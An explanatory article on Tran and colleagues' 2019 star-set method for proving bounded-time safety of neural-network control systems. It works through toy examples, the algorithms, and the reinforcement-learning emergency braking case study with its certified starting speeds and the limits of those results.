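# VeriVITAL's safety verification of reinforcement-learning-controlled cyber-physical systems

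## What does it mean to verify a system controlled by a learned controller?

A cyber-physical system is a physical process, such as the motion of a car or an aircraft, controlled by software. Designers increasingly use neural networks for part of this control, but nobody can determine how a network will behave by inspecting its weights. *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai and colleagues, 2019) gives a method for proving that such a system stays safe for a bounded time from every starting state in a given range.

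Hoang-Dung Tran, Feiyang Cai, Diego Manzanas Lopez, Patrick Musau, Taylor T. Johnson and Xenofon Koutsoukos, all at Vanderbilt University, presented the work at the 2019 International Conference on Embedded Software (EMSOFT) and published it that October in *ACM Transactions on Embedded Computing Systems*. The US National Science Foundation, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded it. Johnson's laboratory is VeriVITAL, short for Verification and Validation for Intelligent and Trustworthy Autonomy. Johnson (2024), in *Neural Network Verification in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*, lists Tran, Manzanas Lopez and Musau among its members and alumni. The paper's main claim is that the team found the whole region of starting distances and speeds for which it can guarantee the safety of an emergency braking system with a controller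 trained by reinforcement learning, while an earlier method based on polyhedra could not prove the system safe.

### The feedback loop

Engineers call the physical part of the system the plant. In the paper's basic setting, the plant is linear and moves in discrete steps. At step k, its state is x(k), for instance a distance and a speed, and its output is y(k) = Cx(k). The neural network F uses that output to compute a command u(k) = F(y(k)), which drives the plant to its next state, x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k). A, B and C are fixed matrices. The cycle repeats every control period. Tran and colleagues call the plant and network together a neural network control system, or NNCS.

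Real cars move continuously rather than in steps. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the more realistic version of the problem that tools face in a yearly friendly competition. The plant follows differential equations in continuous time, and the network receives only samples of the plant's state. In the competition's cruise control problem, the network receives a new sample every 0.1 seconds.

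The networks in the 2019 paper are feedforward, meaning that signals pass from layer to layer without looping back inside the network. Neuron i multiplies each value x_j from the previous layer by a weight ω_ij, sums the results, adds a bias b_i and applies a function f, so its output is f(Σ_j ω_ij x_j + b_i). Here f is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, and within each region the network is a linear function plus a constant. Most of the difficulty in verifying such a network comes from the number of regions, which can be very large.

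A toy example is a network with two hidden neurons, F(x) = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x), which equals −0.5x for every x. It controls a plant whose state is a single number and follows x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), where u(k) = F(x(k)). Each step halves the state, so it approaches zero.

Nobody trained that network, but training would not change how it is verified. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward and adjusts the network's weights to earn more of it. Tran and colleagues obtained their braking controller this way. They trained their cruise controllers to replace a conventional one. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and the verifier analyzes the resulting function F. Training the braking controller also involved a second network, the critic, which estimated how good each action was. The team left the critic out of the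 model it verified because only the actor network issues commands. Every technique surveyed in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) also starts from an existing network. Such a proof does not cover the controller's behavior while it is still learning, and retraining produces a new function that needs a new proof.

### Reachable sets and what counts as safe

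Let X₀ be the set of possible starting states. The reachable set X_k contains every state the system can be in at step k, starting from anywhere in X₀. In the toy system with X₀ = [−1, 1], the reachable sets are [−0.5, 0.5], then [−0.25, 0.25], and so on. The unsafe set contains the states that must never occur, such as those where the car has too little time left to brake. The system is safe up to step k_max if X_k does not overlap the unsafe set for any k from 0 to k_max.

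The definition covers only the steps up to k_max. Tran and Xiang point out that barrier certificates, another family of methods, may give guarantees without a time limit. Bounded-time safety also does not require the controller to accomplish its task. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) use a stricter definition, under which every trajectory must avoid the unsafe states at each step and reach a goal set at some step. The 2019 braking proof covers only avoidance, so a car that stopped much too far from the obstacle would still pass.

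Simulation alone cannot verify the system, because each run follows one starting state and X₀ contains infinitely many. Suppose the toy plant had an actuator five times as strong, so that x(k+1) = x(k) + 5u(k) = −1.5x(k), and suppose states of 2 or more are unsafe. After two steps the state is 2.25 times its starting value, so every start of 8/9 or more fails and every other start in [−1, 1] passes. A tester who draws ten starting points at random and runs each for two steps will miss the failure about 56 per cent of the time. More runs reduce that chance but never to zero, and in a real system nobody knows in advance how small the failing region is. Searching for failures in this way is called falsification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes it as easier than verification and less demanding in its assumptions,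 but a search that finds no counterexample does not guarantee that the system is safe.

A failure found in simulation is normally decisive, since one bad trajectory refutes a claim about all trajectories. It is slightly less certain when the plant is continuous, because a simulator solves the differential equations only approximately. Sasaki and colleagues report that the makers of CORA, a verification tool from Munich, handle this by simulating random runs first and then, if one breaks the specification, confirming that run by reachability analysis.

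### Exact sets, over-approximations and three verdicts

With a linear plant in discrete time and a ReLU network, an algorithm can compute the reachable sets exactly, but the number of pieces can grow quickly because each neuron whose input might be positive or negative can split a set in two. In an example from Johnson's slides, a small network with seven hidden layers of seven neurons turns a cube of inputs into a union of 1,250 polytopes. In a feedback loop, each piece carries over to the next time step, where it can split further.

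*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for control engineers, explains that exact computation is generally intractable for nonlinear plants. The standard remedy is to compute an over-approximation, which is a simpler set (often a box) that contains every state the system can reach at the next step and possibly some it cannot. Repeating the calculation gives a tube of sets that encloses all trajectories. Tran and colleagues offer both options for linear plants, computing exact sets when time allows and one enclosing box per step when it does not.

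An over-approximation can prove that a system is safe, but not that it is unsafe. If the enclosing set does not overlap the unsafe set, then neither does the true reachable set inside it, so the system is safe. If the enclosing and unsafe sets do overlap, the system may still be safe, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that the system never visits.

This leads to three possible verdicts. "Safe" means that a proof covers every starting state in X₀ up to step k_max. "Unsafe" means that someone has found an actual trajectory into the unsafe set. "Uncertain" means neither. Tran and colleagues mention all three, but their published checking algorithm can return only "safe" or "uncertain". It checks the steps in order and returns "uncertain" at the first overlap with the unsafe set, even when the reachable sets are exact and an overlap can be real evidence of danger. The unsafe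 cases in the paper came from separate random simulations of the cruise control system, which the team ran after the verifier had returned "uncertain".

A verifier can return "uncertain" for a system that is safe. Akinwande and colleagues tested their tool on 12 competition problems, eight of which have specifications that hold. The tool certified six of those eight and was inconclusive on the other two, although as far as anyone could tell, nothing was wrong with those systems. Often the sensible response is to use more computation, for example by dividing the set of states into smaller pieces and checking each one.

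### Why the network alone is not enough

Much of the research on neural network verification leaves out the plant and checks only whether a network's outputs stay within given limits for a given range of inputs. Sasaki and colleagues note that most work is still of this kind, and that reasoning about networks inside control systems remains "a key challenge". A control system needs a different specification because, as Tran and Xiang put it, properties of a network concern its outputs, whereas safety of a neural network control system (NNCS) concerns the states of the plant.

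The toy example shows why checking the network alone cannot establish that the system is safe. With the same network, F(x) = −0.5x, the system is safe with the weak actuator and unsafe with the strong one. Every fact about F alone holds in both cases, so deciding whether the system is safe also requires the plant's equations. A real example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Neural networks that replace its large lookup tables have long been a standard test for tools that check networks in isolation. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reached the conclusion in its title through closed-loop verification.

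Analysing the network and the plant separately and then combining the results also goes wrong, even when each analysis is as precise as possible. In the safe version of the toy system, x starts in [−1, 1] and states of 2 or more are unsafe. The network's output range is exactly [−0.5, 0.5]. Adding the two intervals gives [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state, but the true range is [−0.5, 0.5]. The error arises because the sum allows x = 1 to occur with u = 0.5, whereas the network outputs only u = −0.5 when x = 1. At the next step, the inflated interval enters the network and the result is [−2.25, 2.25], which overlaps the unsafe set. The verdict after two steps is therefore "uncertain", even though the system is heading straight to zero. By step ten, the computed interval extends beyond 57 in both directions, while the true one extends about 0.001 on either side of zero.

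Tran and colleagues identify the central obstacle as the growth of a large error in one step's reachable set at each later step, until the sets are useless for proving anything. Manganaris and colleagues trace part of this problem in early tools to their use of boxes, which fit the output sets of neural networks badly and add a little empty space every time they enclose a set that is not a box. Keeping track of which command goes with which state helps most. Tran and colleagues do this with star sets, which describe the state and the command using the same underlying variables.

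### The two problems in the paper

The first problem is the safety check itself. Given a network F, a discrete linear plant and an initial set X₀, decide whether

for all x(0) ∈ X₀ and all k with 0 ≤ k ≤ k_max, S(g(x(k))) holds.

S is the safety requirement, written as linear inequalities. The function g is needed because the natural quantity to constrain is not always a component of the state. In the braking case, that quantity is the time to collision, a nonlinear function of distance, speed and acceleration. This nonlinearity adds a second source of imprecision, because the verifier must apply g to each reachable set before comparing the result with the limit. Tran and colleagues do this by finding the smallest and largest values of g over the set.

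The second problem is the reverse of the first. The task is to find the initial condition of the i-th state variable, x_i(0), that "may" make the system unsafe when the ranges of all the other state variables are fixed. For a car, this means finding how fast it can be going when it detects an obstacle and still be certain to stop in time. The paper calls the answer a safety-critical initial condition and assumes that the variables' starting values are independent.

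Tran and colleagues search forwards from a range of speeds they have proved safe, because they consider the more direct approach, working backwards from the unsafe states, generally intractable for these systems. They raise the upper limit of the range by a small amount δ, run the first problem's check again, and repeat until the verdict changes to "uncertain". They describe the result as the maximum allowable velocity, accurate to within δ, but that accuracy applies only to the highest speed the method can certify. The speed at which the car actually becomes unsafe could be much higher, because the search stops where the proof fails, and a proof can fail on a safe system.

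### How this differs from safe reinforcement learning

Safe reinforcement learning tries to build safety into the learning process. Tran and colleagues divide the field into methods that add safety constraints to the learner's objective and methods that change how it explores, using prior knowledge or a measure of risk to steer it away from dangerous actions. Many of these methods express risk as a probability distribution, so the assurance they give is probabilistic. By contrast, when a verifier returns "safe", no trajectory of the model from X₀ enters the unsafe set by step k_max, however unlikely the starting state.

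Verification gives an absolute guarantee, but only about a model of the system. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer warn that formal verification gives high confidence "only if reality matches the verified model". Measuring a failure rate on real roads requires no equations for the car, but it can never rule out rare failures. Verification can also complement safe reinforcement learning. Tran and colleagues suggest running their method on policies that safe reinforcement learning has already produced, while Fulton and Platzer use proof during learning. As long as their agent's observations agree with the model, it explores only among control choices already verified as safe. When they stop agreeing, it gives up on efficiency and tries to return to conditions the model covers.

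## How does the star-set method follow the system through time?

To keep every command attached to the state that produced it, Tran and colleagues describe both with star sets. A star set, or star, consists of a centre c, basis vectors v₁ to v_m, and linear constraints on the weights α₁ to α_m. It contains every point

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m for which Qα ≤ q.

Q is a matrix and q a vector, so Qα ≤ q is shorthand for a list of linear inequalities. The star is written ⟨c, V, P⟩, where c is the centre, V is the matrix whose columns are the basis vectors, and P stands for the constraints. For example, the square with corners at (±1, ±1) has centre (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and constraints −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1.

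Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues state in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* that a star can represent any bounded convex polyhedron. The method is therefore no less general than earlier ones based on polyhedra, and it is faster. Researchers had already used stars to verify large linear systems, where it is enough to simulate the centre and each basis vector once and then recombine the results with the same α. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes the lab's open-source MATLAB tool of the same name, which applies stars to neural networks and control loops.

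### Affine maps and cuts

Before it applies ReLU, a network layer computes Wx + b from its input x. The matrix W holds the layer's connection weights, which are unrelated to the star's weights α. Applying this step to a star gives another star, ⟨Wc + b, WV, P⟩. Computing the new centre and basis vectors takes one matrix multiplication each, and the constraints P don't change.

A polyhedron stored as inequalities on x takes more computation to map. If the layer has fewer outputs than inputs, W has no inverse, so finding the inequalities on the outputs requires eliminating variables. The lab's earlier polyhedron method also converted repeatedly between a polyhedron's faces and its corners, which can be far more numerous. A cube in 50 dimensions has 100 faces but about 10¹⁵ corners. On the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, the exact star method was more than 70 times faster than the polyhedron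 method.

Cutting a star down to the part where Hx ≤ h is just as simple. Substituting c + Vα for x turns the condition into (HV)α ≤ h − Hc, which adds one linear constraint on α for each row of H. Finding the smallest or largest value of a coordinate over a star is a linear program (optimizing a linear function under linear constraints), for which fast solvers are widely available.

### Splitting a star at a ReLU

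ReLU is linear on each side of zero but not across it. To apply ReLU to x₁ alone in the square above, the algorithm cuts the square at x₁ = 0, because the square extends to both sides of that line. In the right half, ReLU changes nothing, so the star only gains the constraint α₁ ≥ 0. In the left half, ReLU replaces x₁ with zero, so the algorithm sets the first coordinate of the centre and of every basis vector to zero and adds the constraint α₁ ≤ 0. This collapses the left half onto the segment from (0, −1) to (0, 1).

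That segment is already an edge of the right half, so it adds no new outputs. It still matters for control because its points come from different inputs, which were in the left half. The constraint α₁ ≤ 0 preserves this information, which the points' coordinates no longer contain.

The algorithm repeats this for each neuron in the layer and then moves to the next layer. Tran and colleagues say the procedure extends easily to saturating neurons, such as the braking controller's output neuron, a ReLU capped at 1. Such a neuron needs cuts at 0 and 1, so it produces up to three pieces.

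If every neuron split every star, a network with N neurons would produce 2^N stars, or about 10²⁴ for the 80 hidden neurons of the braking controller. No exact algorithm is likely to remove this worst case because, according to the slides for *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. In practice the number is usually far smaller. To avoid needless splits, the algorithm solves linear programs before applying ReLU to find the smallest and largest input each neuron can receive. If the smallest is at least zero, the star passes through unchanged. If the largest is at most zero, the neuron's coordinate becomes zero for the whole star. The star is split only if the input can be either positive or negative. Each split also produces smaller sets, so later neurons are less likely to split them again.

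Solving the linear programs also takes time, so NNV first estimates each neuron's range from the ranges of the individual α's, which takes only arithmetic. The estimate can be too wide, but if it lies entirely on one side of zero, NNV doesn't need to solve the linear program.

### Why the state and the command share weights

None of these operations replaces the α's. They change the centre and the basis vectors or add constraints. After the network has processed a state star ⟨c, V, P⟩, each resulting command star ⟨c_j, V_j, P_j⟩ still uses the same α's, and P_j contains all of P plus the cuts made along the way. Any α that satisfies P_j therefore identifies both a state, c + Vα, and the exact command that the network issues in that state, c_j + V_jα. Substituting both into the plant's equation gives the next state:

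A(c + Vα) + B(c_j + V_jα) = (Ac + Bc_j) + (AV + BV_j)α, with constraints P_j.

This set is also a star. Its constraints select the states that lead to command star j, so the calculation never pairs a state with another state's command.

For example, suppose x starts in [−1, 1], the controller is u = −ReLU(x), and the next state is x + u. The controller moves positive states to zero and leaves negative ones unchanged. The initial star is x = α with −1 ≤ α ≤ 1, and the ReLU neuron splits it at zero.

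- Where α ≥ 0, the command is u = −α, and the next state is α − α = 0.
- Where α ≤ 0, the command is u = 0, and the next state is α.

Together the two stars cover exactly the reachable set, [−1, 0]. At the second step, neither star has points on both sides of zero, so neither splits. The command is zero throughout, and the reachable set is again [−1, 0].

The state lies in [−1, 1] and the command in [−1, 0], so if we treat x and u as independent, their sum lies in [−2, 1]. Repeating the calculation from [−2, 1] gives commands in [−1, 0] again and states in [−3, 1]. The lower limit falls by one at every step because the calculation adds the strongest braking command, which belongs to x = 1, to the most negative state. It also pairs x = 1 with a command of zero, so the upper limit stays at 1 instead of falling to zero.

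The braking system depends on this link at two points in each control cycle. Between the controller and the plant, another network takes the brake command and the car's speed and computes an acceleration. Tran and colleagues explain that methods based on polyhedra or intervals cannot combine these two inputs exactly, because those methods lose the relationship between the inputs. Stars preserve it by representing both inputs as rows of a single description in α.

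### Algorithm 1, with and without boxes

The paper's Algorithm 1 repeats this process at each time step. It takes the network, the plant's matrices, the initial set, the number of steps and a choice of "exact" or "approx". For each star in the current list, it computes the plant's output by applying the matrix C, passes the result through the network, and combines every command star with the state as above. The stars do not depend on one another, so several processor cores can share the work.

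In exact mode, the algorithm stores all the new stars and starts the next step from the full list. If each star splits into just two at each step, there are 1,024 after ten steps and more than a million after twenty. (The pseudocode as printed empties the list of new stars each time it moves to another old one, which would discard most of the reachable set. This is evidently a slip, since the text calls for the union of them all.)

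The approximate mode does the same calculation and then replaces all the new stars with their interval hull, the smallest box with sides parallel to the axes that contains them. Finding the box takes two linear programs per coordinate for each star. The next step starts from that single box, which the algorithm treats as a new star with new α's.

The box fills in the gaps between separate stars and discards the relationships between state variables. Suppose two coordinates are always equal and lie between 0 and 1. The exact set is a diagonal line on which their difference is zero, but the box is the whole unit square, on which the difference ranges from −1 to 1. For a car, the box might include a state that is both the fastest and the closest to the obstacle, even if no trajectory reaches that state. The box also loses the link to the starting state, because the new α's describe positions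 in the box.

The algorithm analyses the network exactly from each new box, so it preserves the link between the current state and the current command. It introduces error only when it draws the box. Tran and colleagues report that this error "does not explode over time", and it stayed small in the braking experiments, but this is an observation about their systems, not a theorem. For example, if a plant turns its two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at each step, with no control, a square of states stays the same size. Boxing it after every turn multiplies its width by √2, so after ten steps the computed square is 32 times too wide. The braking plant changes much more gently, since one step reduces the distance by only a fifteenth of the speed.

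The current version of NNV uses a similar name for a different approximation. The "approx-star" method in NNV's *Star Set Reachability* page avoids splits inside the network. For a neuron whose input x ranges from l < 0 to r > 0, it adds one new weight to stand for the output y and requires only that

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ r(x − l)/(r − l).

These inequalities describe a triangle that contains the graph of ReLU. They give a single star that is slightly too large but still shares its α's with the input. In the example above, where u = −y, the triangle allows any y from 0 to 0.5 at x = 0, although the true value is 0. The next state, x − y, still ranges over exactly [−1, 0]. At least in this example, keeping the state and command linked matters more than knowing the network's output exactly.

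### When the result is exact

Tran and colleagues prove by induction that the exact mode produces the exact reachable sets (Lemma 3.4 of the paper). The initial set is exact because the user supplies it. The inductive step assumes that the stars at step k cover exactly the reachable states. Affine maps and cuts introduce no error, and ReLU is affine on each piece after a cut, so the command stars give the exact command for each state. The plant's next state is a linear function of its current state and the command, so the stars at step k + 1 are also exact.

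For this argument to hold, the initial set must be a star or a union of stars. The neurons must be piecewise linear, like ReLU or its saturating version, because a smooth curve such as the hyperbolic tangent cannot be cut into finitely many linear pieces. The plant must be linear and move in discrete steps, with no random disturbance in the equations. The lemma also assumes exact arithmetic, but ordinary linear programming solvers round their results.

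In exact mode, the algorithm can trace any unsafe state back to the initial states that lead to it, which is impossible with boxes. It can do this because the α's remain those of the initial set. Suppose states of −0.5 or less were unsafe in the example above. After two steps, one star is the point zero and the other is x = α with −1 ≤ α ≤ 0. Adding α ≤ −0.5 to the second star's constraints leaves −1 ≤ α ≤ −0.5, and substituting these values into the initial star gives every starting state that leads to an unsafe one at that step. NNV can use this to return a complete set of counterexamples for a linear plant, although the 2019 paper's own safety check does not.

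### Checking a nonlinear safety measure

Algorithm 2 checks safety by comparing the unsafe values with the interval between the minimum and maximum of a nonlinear measure g, such as the time to collision, over a star. It uses only this interval because the image of a star under g is generally not a star and may be very hard to compute.

This is sound only if the interval contains every value that g takes. Many optimization routines climb from a starting guess to the nearest peak. If g peaks at 0.8 in one part of the set and at 1.2 in another, and values above 1 are unsafe, a routine that stops at 0.8 leads the algorithm to declare an unsafe system safe. A proof needs a number that g never exceeds, even if that number is somewhat higher than g's true maximum.

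For braking, Tran and colleagues use the inverse of the time to collision, which rises with danger and avoids some divisions by zero. They bounded it using the separate ranges of distance, speed and acceleration in each reachable set. That loosens the result, since it ignores how the three vary together, but it makes a true bound easy to find. For a car at distance d > 0, with speed v and constant acceleration a, their formula simplifies to

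1/TTC = (v + √(v² + 2ad)) / 2d,

or zero if the car stops before reaching the obstacle. This value never falls when v or a rises, and it never rises when d does. Its maximum over a box of states is therefore at one known corner, with the shortest distance, the highest speed and the weakest braking. Evaluating the formula there gives a global bound with no search at all. Tran and colleagues do not explain whether they did this or used a general optimizer.

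### Plants with nonlinear equations

For a nonlinear plant, such as a car with air resistance, Tran and colleagues use CORA, the Munich reachability tool, for the physical part of the calculation. CORA represents sets as zonotopes, among other shapes. A zonotope is a star in which each α ranges freely from −1 to 1. CORA divides the time between two commands into smaller steps. In each step, it replaces the equations with a linear approximation and enlarges the set enough to cover the approximation error. The last set becomes the input to the network, which the star algorithm still analyses exactly. In the cruise control tutorial in NNV's *Control Systems* documentation, the controller acts every 0.1 seconds and CORA's steps last 0.01 seconds, so five seconds of driving take 500 steps.

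The result can only be an over-approximation, because a nonlinear plant generally bends a set with flat sides into one with curved sides, which no finite collection of stars can match exactly. The added margin covers the difference but also becomes part of the next step's input. Tran and colleagues don't describe a way to carry the shared α's through CORA's calculation, so some of the link between state and command may be lost where it helped most.

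### Limits of the method

Algorithm 1's guarantee ends at k_max, even when a longer one is possible. In the small example, the reachable set is [−1, 0] after one step and again after two, so it must stay [−1, 0] forever, but the algorithm does not check for such repetition.

Network size is a harder limit. The largest controller in the 2019 paper has 200 hidden neurons, which is very small by the standards of modern machine learning. The approximate mode has the same worst-case growth in the number of stars, because it computes its box only after all the splitting in the network is finished. Dividing the initial set into smaller parts reduces the number of splits in each part but leaves more parts to check.

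With a discrete plant, the proof covers only the sampling instants. The braking model has a step of 1/15 of a second, and a car at 25 metres per second travels about 1.7 metres in that time. The distance to a stationary obstacle only shrinks as the car approaches, so a collision between two instants would still be detected at the next one. But a quantity that can rise and fall within a step, such as the swing of a lightly damped pendulum, could exceed its limit and return without any reachable set including the violation.

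## What was proved about the reinforcement-learning braking controller?

The main test case was an advanced emergency braking system (AEBS) in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In each run, a car accelerates to a chosen speed and holds it until its perception system detects a stationary vehicle ahead. A neural network then controls the brake. It should stop the car before the obstacle without leaving a long gap.

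### Training the controller

Tran and colleagues trained the network with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a reinforcement learning algorithm for actions that vary continuously, such as brake force. DDPG trains the actor, which issues the commands, alongside the critic, which predicts long-run reward. It adjusts the actor's weights towards actions with a higher predicted reward.

The reward is zero while the car is braking, so the total depends only on how the run ends. The penalty for a collision is 0.01 times the impulse of the impact. The penalty for stopping more than 5 metres from the obstacle is 1.6(d − 5) + 20, where d is the distance in metres, so stopping 10 metres away loses 28 points. There is no penalty for stopping within 5 metres of the obstacle.

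With these penalties, a slow crash may lose fewer points than a safe stop. If the impulse is in newton-seconds, a 1,500-kilogram car that hits the obstacle at 1 metre per second and stops dead loses about 15 points, while one that stops just outside the 5-metre line loses 20. A controller could therefore score well and still crash occasionally, which is a good reason to check it separately after training.

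Training ran for 1,000 episodes. The starting speed varied uniformly between 90 and 100 kilometres per hour (25 to 27.8 metres per second), and the starting distance was about 100 metres. The trained actor network takes distance and speed as inputs, has hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLU neurons, and outputs a brake command between 0 and 1. In the run that Tran and colleagues plot, the car started braking 97.3 metres from the obstacle at 25.55 metres per second and stopped 1.88 metres short of it after 128 steps, or 8.53 seconds.

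### The model of the car

The verifier needs equations for the car. With a step of 1/15 of a second, distance d, speed v and acceleration u, the plant is

d(k+1) = d(k) − v(k)/15 and v(k+1) = v(k) + u(k)/15.

These equations would hold for almost any vehicle, since they only describe how speed changes distance and acceleration changes speed. The 80-neuron network between the controller and the plant computes how hard this particular car slows down for a given brake command at a given speed, so the verifier has to pass every reachable set through two networks at every step.

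The equations hold speed constant within each step, so they overstate how far a braking car travels. The excess adds up to about 0.85 metres over a complete stop from 25.5 metres per second. This error is cautious because it puts the modelled car closer to the obstacle.

The second network's accuracy is harder to establish. To check the whole model, Tran and colleagues built it in Simulink, ran it and CARLA from the same starting state, and compared the trajectories. Based on the plotted curves, they report that the model captures the car's behaviour "very well". They give no bound on the difference, and the verifier treats the model as exact. The proof therefore applies to the CARLA car only to the extent that the model matches it, including at starting speeds and distances for which the paper plots no comparison. Small differences can matter. In the 2020 paper on NNV, Tran and colleagues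 found that adding a little friction changed some cruise control verdicts from safe to unsafe.

### The safety rule

The rule is that the time to collision, at the car's current speed and acceleration, must stay longer than the time the car would need to stop under full braking. Tran and colleagues use the car's braking performance at different speeds to approximate this stopping time as τ(v) ≈ v/12.5 seconds, which implies a deceleration of 12.5 metres per second squared, or about 1.3 times gravity. Ordinary road tyres usually allow less deceleration, so a real car would probably need a smaller constant, which would make the safe region smaller.

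The verifier uses the inverses of both times, so the condition becomes 1/TTC < 12.5/v. A car that is 97 metres from the obstacle, travelling at 25.5 metres per second and not yet braking, satisfies this condition. Its inverse time to collision is 25.5/97 = 0.263 per second, and the limit is 12.5/25.5 = 0.490 per second. At that speed it would hit the obstacle in 3.8 seconds, and it needs about 2 seconds to stop.

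Whenever the rule holds, full braking can still prevent the collision. At its current acceleration, the car would take longer than τ to reach the obstacle. Full braking stops the car within τ, and the car travels no farther in that time than it would at its current acceleration.

A controller that brakes late but hard enough can fail the check without ever hitting anything. For a car that isn't braking, the rule requires twice the full-braking distance. For example, a car 30 metres away at 20 metres per second could stop in 16 metres, but if it isn't braking yet, it breaks the rule because its inverse time to collision is 0.667, above the limit of 0.625. Nothing in the training reward discouraged late braking.

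The extra strictness is useful because the proofs cover only a few seconds. In the model, a car that starts 97 metres from the obstacle at 25.5 metres per second and never brakes hits it at step 58, so a 50-step check for collisions alone would find no violation. The same car breaks the time-to-collision rule at step 27.

### Stars against polyhedra and intervals

Tran and colleagues compared the methods on one small set of starting states, with distances from 97 to 97.5 metres and speeds from 25.2 to 25.5 metres per second. The lab's earlier polyhedron method and an interval method from another group did not preserve the link between brake command and speed, and their sets were too loose to be useful after only two steps.

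Both star methods ran for 50 steps. Because the exact method gives the true range of each variable, the team could measure the error of the approximate one directly, as the largest gap between the two methods' upper or lower limits. It was almost zero for the first 45 steps and very small for the last five. The approximate method was also much faster, as the running times reported by Tran and colleagues show:

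| Time steps | Exact stars (seconds) | Approximate stars (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.47 | 10.07 |
| 10 | 32.24 | 21.09 |
| 20 | 162.95 | 42.86 |
| 30 | 400.13 | 63.98 |
| 40 | 532.1 | 83.3 |
| 50 | 831 | 104.44 |

The approximate method takes about 2 seconds for every step, since each step starts from a single box. The exact method slows down as the number of stars grows, and its last ten steps took about 30 seconds each. That is still far faster than the worst case, in which the number of stars would at least double at every step. The starting set is so small that most neurons' inputs probably stay on one side of zero across the whole set.

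These times are fine for checking a design in advance but much too long for checks while the car is moving, because 50 steps cover only 3.3 seconds of driving.

The team then checked the safety rule over 60 steps for the same starting set. Their minimum was 30 steps, which is how long full braking takes from 25 metres per second. The largest possible inverse time to collision stayed below the limit throughout, so the modelled car is safe for 4 seconds from every start in that set. This is the clearest result in the case study, and the polyhedron method couldn't prove it.

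### The search for safe starting speeds

A set half a metre wide covers very few of the situations an emergency brake must handle, so Tran and colleagues then mapped the safe starting conditions over a wider range. They took the perception system's range as 100 metres, assumed that the car is at least 10 metres away when braking begins, and capped the speed at 35 metres per second, roughly a motorway limit.

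The analysis also excluded starting states from which no controller could stop in time. Under full braking, a car moving at v metres per second travels v²/25 metres before stopping, so it can stop within d metres only if v is below √(25d). This limit reaches the speed cap of 35 metres per second at 49 metres.

Tran and colleagues divided the remaining distances into nine bands, each 10 metres wide. In each band, they raised the top starting speed until the verifier could no longer prove safety for 50 steps. The table gives the highest speed they certified in each band, next to the full-braking limit calculated from their formula at the band's near end, where stopping is hardest.

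| Starting distance (m) | Highest certified speed (m/s) | Full-braking limit (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 4 | 15.8 |
| 20–30 | 7 | 22.4 |
| 30–40 | 8 | 27.4 |
| 40–50 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 50–60 | 15 | 35 |
| 60–70 | 19 | 35 |
| 70–80 | 21 | 35 |
| 80–90 | 24 | 35 |
| 90–100 | 26 | 35 |

The certified speed is about a quarter of the full-braking limit in the nearest band and about three quarters in the farthest. The controller's gentle braking may explain part of the gap. In the plotted run, the controller took about 95 metres to make a stop that full braking could have made in 26. The strictness of the rule and looseness in the computed sets may also contribute. The published results don't separate these causes.

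### Did the search find the "entire region"?

Tran and colleagues write that they determined "the entire region of the initial conditions" for which the system's safety is guaranteed. This is true almost by definition if "guaranteed" means "certified by this search", but the results don't show that the table contains every safe starting condition, because the search stops at the first "uncertain" verdict, which a safe system can also receive. For the braking system, unlike the cruise controllers, the team reports no simulations above the certified speeds that might have revealed real failures.

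There are reasons to suspect that the true region is larger. Each band is 20 times as wide as the starting set on which the approximate method was so accurate, and the method may be less accurate on wider sets. Each band also has a single speed limit, so a car 19 metres away gets the same limit of 4 metres per second as a car 10 metres away, while a car 21 metres away gets 7. With narrower bands, higher speeds could probably be certified at the far end of each current band. Checking the speeds in thin slices, instead of always including every slower speed in the same set, might also raise the limits. The entries are all whole numbers, which suggests that the search raised the speed by 1 metre per second at a time, so a finer search could raise the limits slightly.

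Every training run began at about 100 metres and between 25 and 27.8 metres per second. Only the last row of the table overlaps with those conditions, and it stops at 26 metres per second. Nearly two thirds of the range of starting speeds used in training is therefore uncertified, even at the distance where the controller trained most. (Tran and colleagues don't make this comparison or those below, but the numbers come from their paper.)

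The other eight rows concern starts that never occurred in training. Some of these states will still have come up during training, as the car braked from 100 metres. The controller has no memory, so a car that starts 50 metres away at 15 metres per second gets the same command as one that passes through that state halfway through a longer stop. One advantage of verification over testing on typical cases is that a proof doesn't depend on whether a state appeared in the training data, so the certified speeds in these rows are as secure as the others.

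### What is guaranteed at the last step?

Fifty steps last 3.3 seconds, but the plotted stop took 8.53 seconds. Even the 60-step proof covers less than half of that stop. The team's minimum of 30 steps corresponds to the time full braking would take, and the learned controller takes about four times as long. So for starts like the plotted one, the proof ends while the car is still moving towards the obstacle.

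The rule holds at the last verified step, so the modelled car has not hit anything by then, and a simple backup system could still stop it in time by applying full braking at that moment. The proof does not show that the learned controller would brake hard enough by itself afterwards.

It might be possible to extend the guarantee beyond 50 steps without a longer calculation. The controller has no memory, so if a car is back inside the certified region at step 50, the same proof covers it for another 50 steps. Someone could check whether the reachable sets at step 50 lie inside the region in the table, but Tran and colleagues don't report doing this. The table alone couldn't extend the guarantee to the end of a stop, because it leaves out the last 10 metres and the controller is trained to stop within the last 5.

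### What if the distance reading is wrong?

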